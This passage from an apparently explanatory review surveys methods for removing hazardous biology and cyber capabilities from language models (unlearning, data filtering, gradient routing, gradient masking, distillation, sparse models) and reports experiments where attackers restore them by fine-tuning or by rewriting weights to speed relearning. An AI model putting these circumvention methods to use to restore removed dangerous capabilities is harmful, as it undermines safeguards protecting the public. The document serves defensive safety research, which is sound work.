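This works best if the stored change is precise. Their unlearning method, K-FADE, looks for the change δ that raises the loss on the forget set most for a fixed amount of disturbance to the retain set. If the disturbance is approximately ½ δᵀGδ, the best direction is

δ ∝ G⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the forget-set loss and G is a table of second derivatives that measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the retain set are to each pair of weights. The inverse matrix plays the same part as in Optimal Brain Surgeon, and the full table is again far too large to compute, so K-FADE approximates it layer by layer.

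On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and the MMLU score from 58.4% to 57.2%. It resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia better than RMU and ELM did, but did not withstand fine-tuning on biology papers. Adding the stored weight change again after fine-tuning lowered the biology score, even in models fine-tuned directly on the hazardous text. This restored only part of the original effect, though it worked much better with K-FADE's change than with RMU's or ELM's.

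The procedure takes almost no compute, since it is one addition per weight, and the company can test the result before the customer uses it. The company should also check that the model still has the skill the customer was paying for.

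## Does it help to keep the capability separate from the start of training?

Pruning, unlearning and hardening all begin with a model that has already learned the unwanted skill and mixed it with everything else it knows. A developer who controls training can avoid this by leaving the relevant text out of the training data, confining what the model learns from that text to weights that are easy to delete, or training a new network to copy only the behaviour worth keeping.

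### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and the others on the same text with most of the documents related to biological weapons removed.

Examining every document closely would have taken too much compute, so the filter had two stages. The first used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on hazardous biology. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of documents. On a labelled test set, this stage caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each flagged document was hazardous. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute needed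 to train the model.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training, but used the classifier in the last stage, when the model trains on better and more specialised text. In that stage, it deleted about 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter.

The researchers had to fix WMDP before they could measure the effect, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the four options together, and compared the probability it gave each one.

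| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, and around ten points above guessing when the options were shown. Either the models retained some knowledge or the remaining questions still had shortcuts. Filtering hardly changed general ability. However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology to begin with, because the researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the full test.

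The main result is that the filtered models' scores stayed low even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By the researchers' count, this was more than ten times the retraining that earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text.

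The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion that the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. In one test, they took the documents that the filter had removed and retrained the models on the 80,000 that the classifier rated most hazardous. The models learned less from these than from the same amount of text from the scientific papers. An attacker with access to the right papers would still have the data they need.

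### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. But none of their defences worked when they both fine-tuned a model and put the abstract in its prompt.

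Filtering also seems to work badly on tendencies. Other researchers had trained models on text without toxic or other harmful material, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works on knowledge because a precise fact can only come from the few documents that contain it, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. With pruning, by contrast, Orgad and colleagues had more success with harmful answers than with facts.

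The results vary by subject and by filter. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering narrow scientific topics doesn't give durable protection. Developers publish too little about how much they filtered for anyone to work out why. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

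Skills that draw on large amounts of harmless text are probably the hardest to filter out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking even though Moonshot cut material from its training data, and a filter strict enough to prevent that would probably have to remove a lot of ordinary programming text too.

### Giving the skill its own weights

Filters miss things, and whatever they miss trains the whole model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping the hazardous text in the training data but controlling which weights learn from it. In its simplest form, the method adds one factor to the ordinary training step:

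w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where m depends on both the weight and the example. With m = 1 the weight learns as usual, and with m = 0 it ignores the example. If m is 0 everywhere except in a reserved part of the network whenever the example is hazardous, then only the reserved part learns from it directly. After training, the developer deletes that part. This is still pruning, but nobody has to estimate which weights matter for the skill, because the developer chose them in advance.

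Cloud and colleagues applied the factor to the signals that flow backwards through chosen neurons, not to each weight separately. They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to handle stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total. They added spare neurons to some layers and routed selected words in the forest stories to these neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

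To imitate a filter that misses some of its targets, the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary ones. With incomplete labels, routing removed more of the skill than filtering did, and still did better after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most durable method. Routing did no better than RMU once the researchers allowed for the general damage it caused, which grew with the amount of text they routed.

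Routing can also deal with hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the reserved neurons. When the model then trains on an unlabelled forest story, those neurons respond to it and improve the model's predictions. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so training pushes them less to learn about forests. In a separate model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the running total that passes between layers. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

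They also tried a model with 700 million parameters and a more relevant subject. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94 and on hazardous biology by 1.69, so the deletion alone wasn't selective. They then retrained the model for 32 steps on web text, and for up to 20 more on two documents about hazardous biology. At the best point in that retraining, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original level, while the loss on web text was only 0.03 above. The model's ability in hazardous biology was harder to restore than its general ability, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

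### Cleaner separation with imperfect labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with selective gradient masking. The method reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer, then treats three kinds of text differently.

- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
- A sample of text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
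- All other text trains the model normally.

They apply the factor m directly to each weight, as in the formula above. The earlier version blocked signals at the neurons, which disturbs what other weights learn from the same example and lets some weights outside the reserved part learn from hazardous text.

To find out how much gets past the labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run of a 64-million-parameter model, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They define leakage as the ratio of the two numbers:

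leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns everything it can from whatever the filter misses. Keeping the capability separate from the start of training held leakage to 2% or less, even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into those weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the largest open models are tens of thousands of times bigger. Spanish and English are also much easier to tell apart than vaccine research and weapons research.

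### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so an article on medicine or chemistry could contain plenty of biology without being labelled biology. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared the result with models trained without the biology articles, and with models trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

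Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strict filter did, though less than the filter that removed only biology. But it slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting 5–6% of the training compute.

The researchers then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

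| How they removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

A relearning test needs a control model that never learned the capability, and the strictly filtered model is close to one. The RMU model recovered the capability with 86% less training than the filtered model needed to learn it, while the masked model needed at least as much. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed roughly two-thirds of that amount in additional training to recover.

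This is a much better result than any unlearning method has achieved on a finished model, and the drawbacks were modest. Some of the early resistance may arise because the masked model is slightly worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training was stopped early to make it equally weak in general, and the two models' recovery matched in the later stages. They judged success only by how well the models predicted text, because models this small do too badly on tests such as WMDP for the scores to be meaningful. They expect the method, like filtering, to be weak against someone who puts the missing facts in the prompt.

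Keeping the capability separate lets a company get two models from a single training run. It could give the complete model to vetted biosecurity researchers and publish the other. Filtering the training data would require two runs, or fine-tuning the filtered model on the missing subject afterwards, which may not teach it as well.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A developer who has already trained a model can still get something like a fresh start through distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. For each word in a text, the student minimises

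Σ p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

where the sum runs over every possible next word v. This is zero when the two networks give every word the same probability.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* how little can be learned from a model's outputs about what it could relearn. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the oracle on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. But when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the other student, which was about as slow as the oracle. They got the same result when the skill to remove was multiplication and division.

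So no test of outputs alone could have distinguished the two students. Unlearning methods that train a model to behave as if it had never seen the hazardous text can fully achieve that behavior and still leave the skill easy to restore.

In practice a developer has no oracle, but can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean or multiplication with each of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized one. The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Students were less resistant when the teacher retained more of the suppressed capability. The arithmetic teacher made with RMU still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method, and its student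 was the least resistant to relearning of the three.

Distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. The student can learn from unlabelled text because the teacher's outputs no longer show the skill.

### What distillation costs

Training a student from random weights takes about as much work as training a model, so Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper version. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

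student's starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets how much noise to add. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when both are 1 the student starts from scratch. The student is then trained to match the undamaged teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on permitted tasks. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of training on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original model.

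The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and keeping general ability. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and applying unlearning to the teacher first would add little to their costs.

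A distilled student keeps much less of the original network than a lottery ticket does. A ticket keeps its original starting weights, and the mask that selects them comes from training on all the data, including anything hazardous. These weights and the mask help a ticket learn quickly, but they could also make a removed skill easier to relearn. A student that starts from random weights inherits neither. UNDO is an intermediate case because its student starts from a degraded copy of the old network.

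### Sparse models

A developer could also train a model whose skills are separate from each other, without deciding in advance which one might need to be removed. One way is to allow the model very few connections. Michaud and colleagues separated skills in small networks by adding a sparsity penalty late in training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed sparsity throughout training, in models that OpenAI trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero.

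They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark task needed only nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

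Supermasks show that finding a small part that works doesn't prove the model relies on it. Gao and colleagues therefore tested what happened when they deleted only the part they had found. Performance on the task dropped severely, which is good evidence that the skill was in that part. But they ran this test to check their explanation, not to remove a skill safely, and the main experiments don't measure what else the deletion damaged or how quickly retraining would reverse it.

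There is some reason to expect damage elsewhere, because the components behind the quotation-mark task have 41 connections to the rest of the model and the task uses only nine of them. For harder tasks, the researchers found that concepts were still spread over several components that also did other jobs, although much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have an identifiable role of their own, far more than in ordinary models, which would help a developer decide what to delete.

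This approach takes too much compute to be practical for now. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best models. A company could train a sparse model to study how skills separate, but the model could not compete with Kimi K3.

### Removable experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts model usually learns by itself which expert handles which text, so there is no reason to expect a virology expert that someone could delete. An older design called DEMix assigns each expert a subject instead. To test whether such an expert can be removed cleanly, Cloud and colleagues trained a version with one expert in each layer for forest stories and one for everything else, then deleted the forest expert.

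This worked only when every forest story was labelled. If any labels were missing, the model predicted forest stories better after the deletion than before. The unlabelled stories had gone to the general expert, which learned about forests from them and had been trained on far more stories overall. Each layer uses only one expert per story, so the forest expert could not learn from the stories that the labels missed. A separate compartment is therefore not enough, because the way the model uses it during training also matters.

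Cloud and colleagues got better results by combining experts with gradient routing. They trained a simple agent to walk to either of two kinds of square on a five-by-five grid, one wanted and one unwanted, and labelled the kind it reached in only some episodes. Labelled episodes trained only the matching expert. They then steered the agent by relying on the expert for wanted squares. With labels in 5% of episodes, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. They didn't try to retrain the unwanted behaviour, and results from such a simple task may not carry over to language models.

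### Why an empty model can still learn quickly

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) argues that a model with no trace of the hazardous data doesn't necessarily have to learn the subject from the beginning, contrary to the intuition behind the case for filtering.

They define recovery time as the number of training steps an attacker needs:

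recovery time = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

where θₜ is the weights after t steps of some chosen retraining procedure, L is the average loss on the forbidden task and ε is the loss at which the attacker is satisfied. A developer who wants to guarantee a long recovery time has to consider the fastest procedure available to the attacker.

Perfect filtering meets a standard close to Deeb and Roger's definition of deletion, because a model's weights can't depend on the contents of documents it was never trained on. But Rosati and colleagues give an example of a model that has no information about a task and still learns it in one step.

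The input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The model has one weight, a, and outputs a · x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs 0 whatever the input, and nobody could learn anything about the right answer from it. The squared error is

L = ½(ax − x)² = ½(a − 1)²

because x² is always 1. The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and every answer is now correct.

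The model learned so fast because its input was already in the right form and only one number was missing. Something similar could happen in a language model. A filter aimed at weapons lets through textbooks, medical papers and general science, and a model that has learned from them may need to learn very little more to gain the dangerous capability.

### The same model in faster or slower weights

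Recovery time can also differ between two models that behave identically. Suppose a network uses two weights only through their product, p · q. Multiplying p by ten and dividing q by ten changes nothing about its outputs. But a training step of size η changes the product by approximately

−η · (p² + q²) · ∂L/∂(pq)

If both weights are 1, the factor in brackets is 2. If they are 10 and 0.1, it is about 100, so the product moves 50 times as far in one step. SpecDef, the hardening method described earlier, uses this kind of rewriting to obstruct training, but an attacker can also use it to speed training up.

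A model contains the same information however its weights are written, so no measure of information can distinguish a version that recovers the capability quickly from one that recovers it slowly. Any minimum recovery time guaranteed by such a measure must therefore hold for the fastest version too.

The order of the training data has a similar effect. Rosati and colleagues taught a model with 160 million parameters a task at different points in a longer course of training on other text. The later the model had learned the task, the faster it tended to recover it. They also worked through an example with a single weight, which holds just as much information about the old data wherever that data came in the sequence, but recovery takes longer when the data came early.

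### Retesting the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then used two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one with the strong filter. They rewrote the weights so that the filtered model would train faster and the unfiltered model would train slower, without changing what either model did. They retrained every version on WMDP biology questions and set aside 100 questions for testing.

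| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on the other 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train slower | 225 | 42.7% |

With the questions in their original form, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model and did worse on new questions. With the questions rewritten, it learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model and finished with almost the same accuracy on them, 69.3% against 68.9%. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made it look more resistant than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text.

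The experiment is too limited to support the claim in the paper's introduction that the filtered models' resistance is merely an artifact of how their weights were written. It covers one benchmark, three repetitions and a fixed budget of 293 steps. On new questions, the faster filtered model still finished six points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, although a gap of that size could be chance with only 100 questions. All four versions also used the same learning rate, and a different rate might have suited each better.

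The retest also used a different kind of training data. O'Brien and colleagues had retrained their models on scientific papers and then tested whether they could answer questions, while Rosati and colleagues trained directly on the questions. A model can improve at multiple-choice questions by learning what the correct answers tend to look like. On the full set of biology questions, which the retest used, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, about what the filtered model scored before retraining. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have little to do with biology.

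Rosati and colleagues argue that a fair test should compare the fastest version of each model that an attacker could reach. They sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one, so the most useful comparison is missing. If rewriting also sped up the unfiltered model, filtering might regain its lead.

Their mathematical point doesn't depend on this experiment, and it applies to routing and distillation as much as to filtering. Shilov and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured how slowly their models relearned by retraining the weights in the form training had left them. Rosati and colleagues showed how much that form can matter, using a very small BERT model that had unlearned two categories of news. The model took 280 steps to recover from the released weights and 25 after the weights were rewritten, although they made the comparison only once. Filtering or unlearning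 may still slow an attacker down, so they don't conclude that either is useless. But a developer who wants to promise slow relearning has to show that it stays slow when the attacker chooses how to write the weights.
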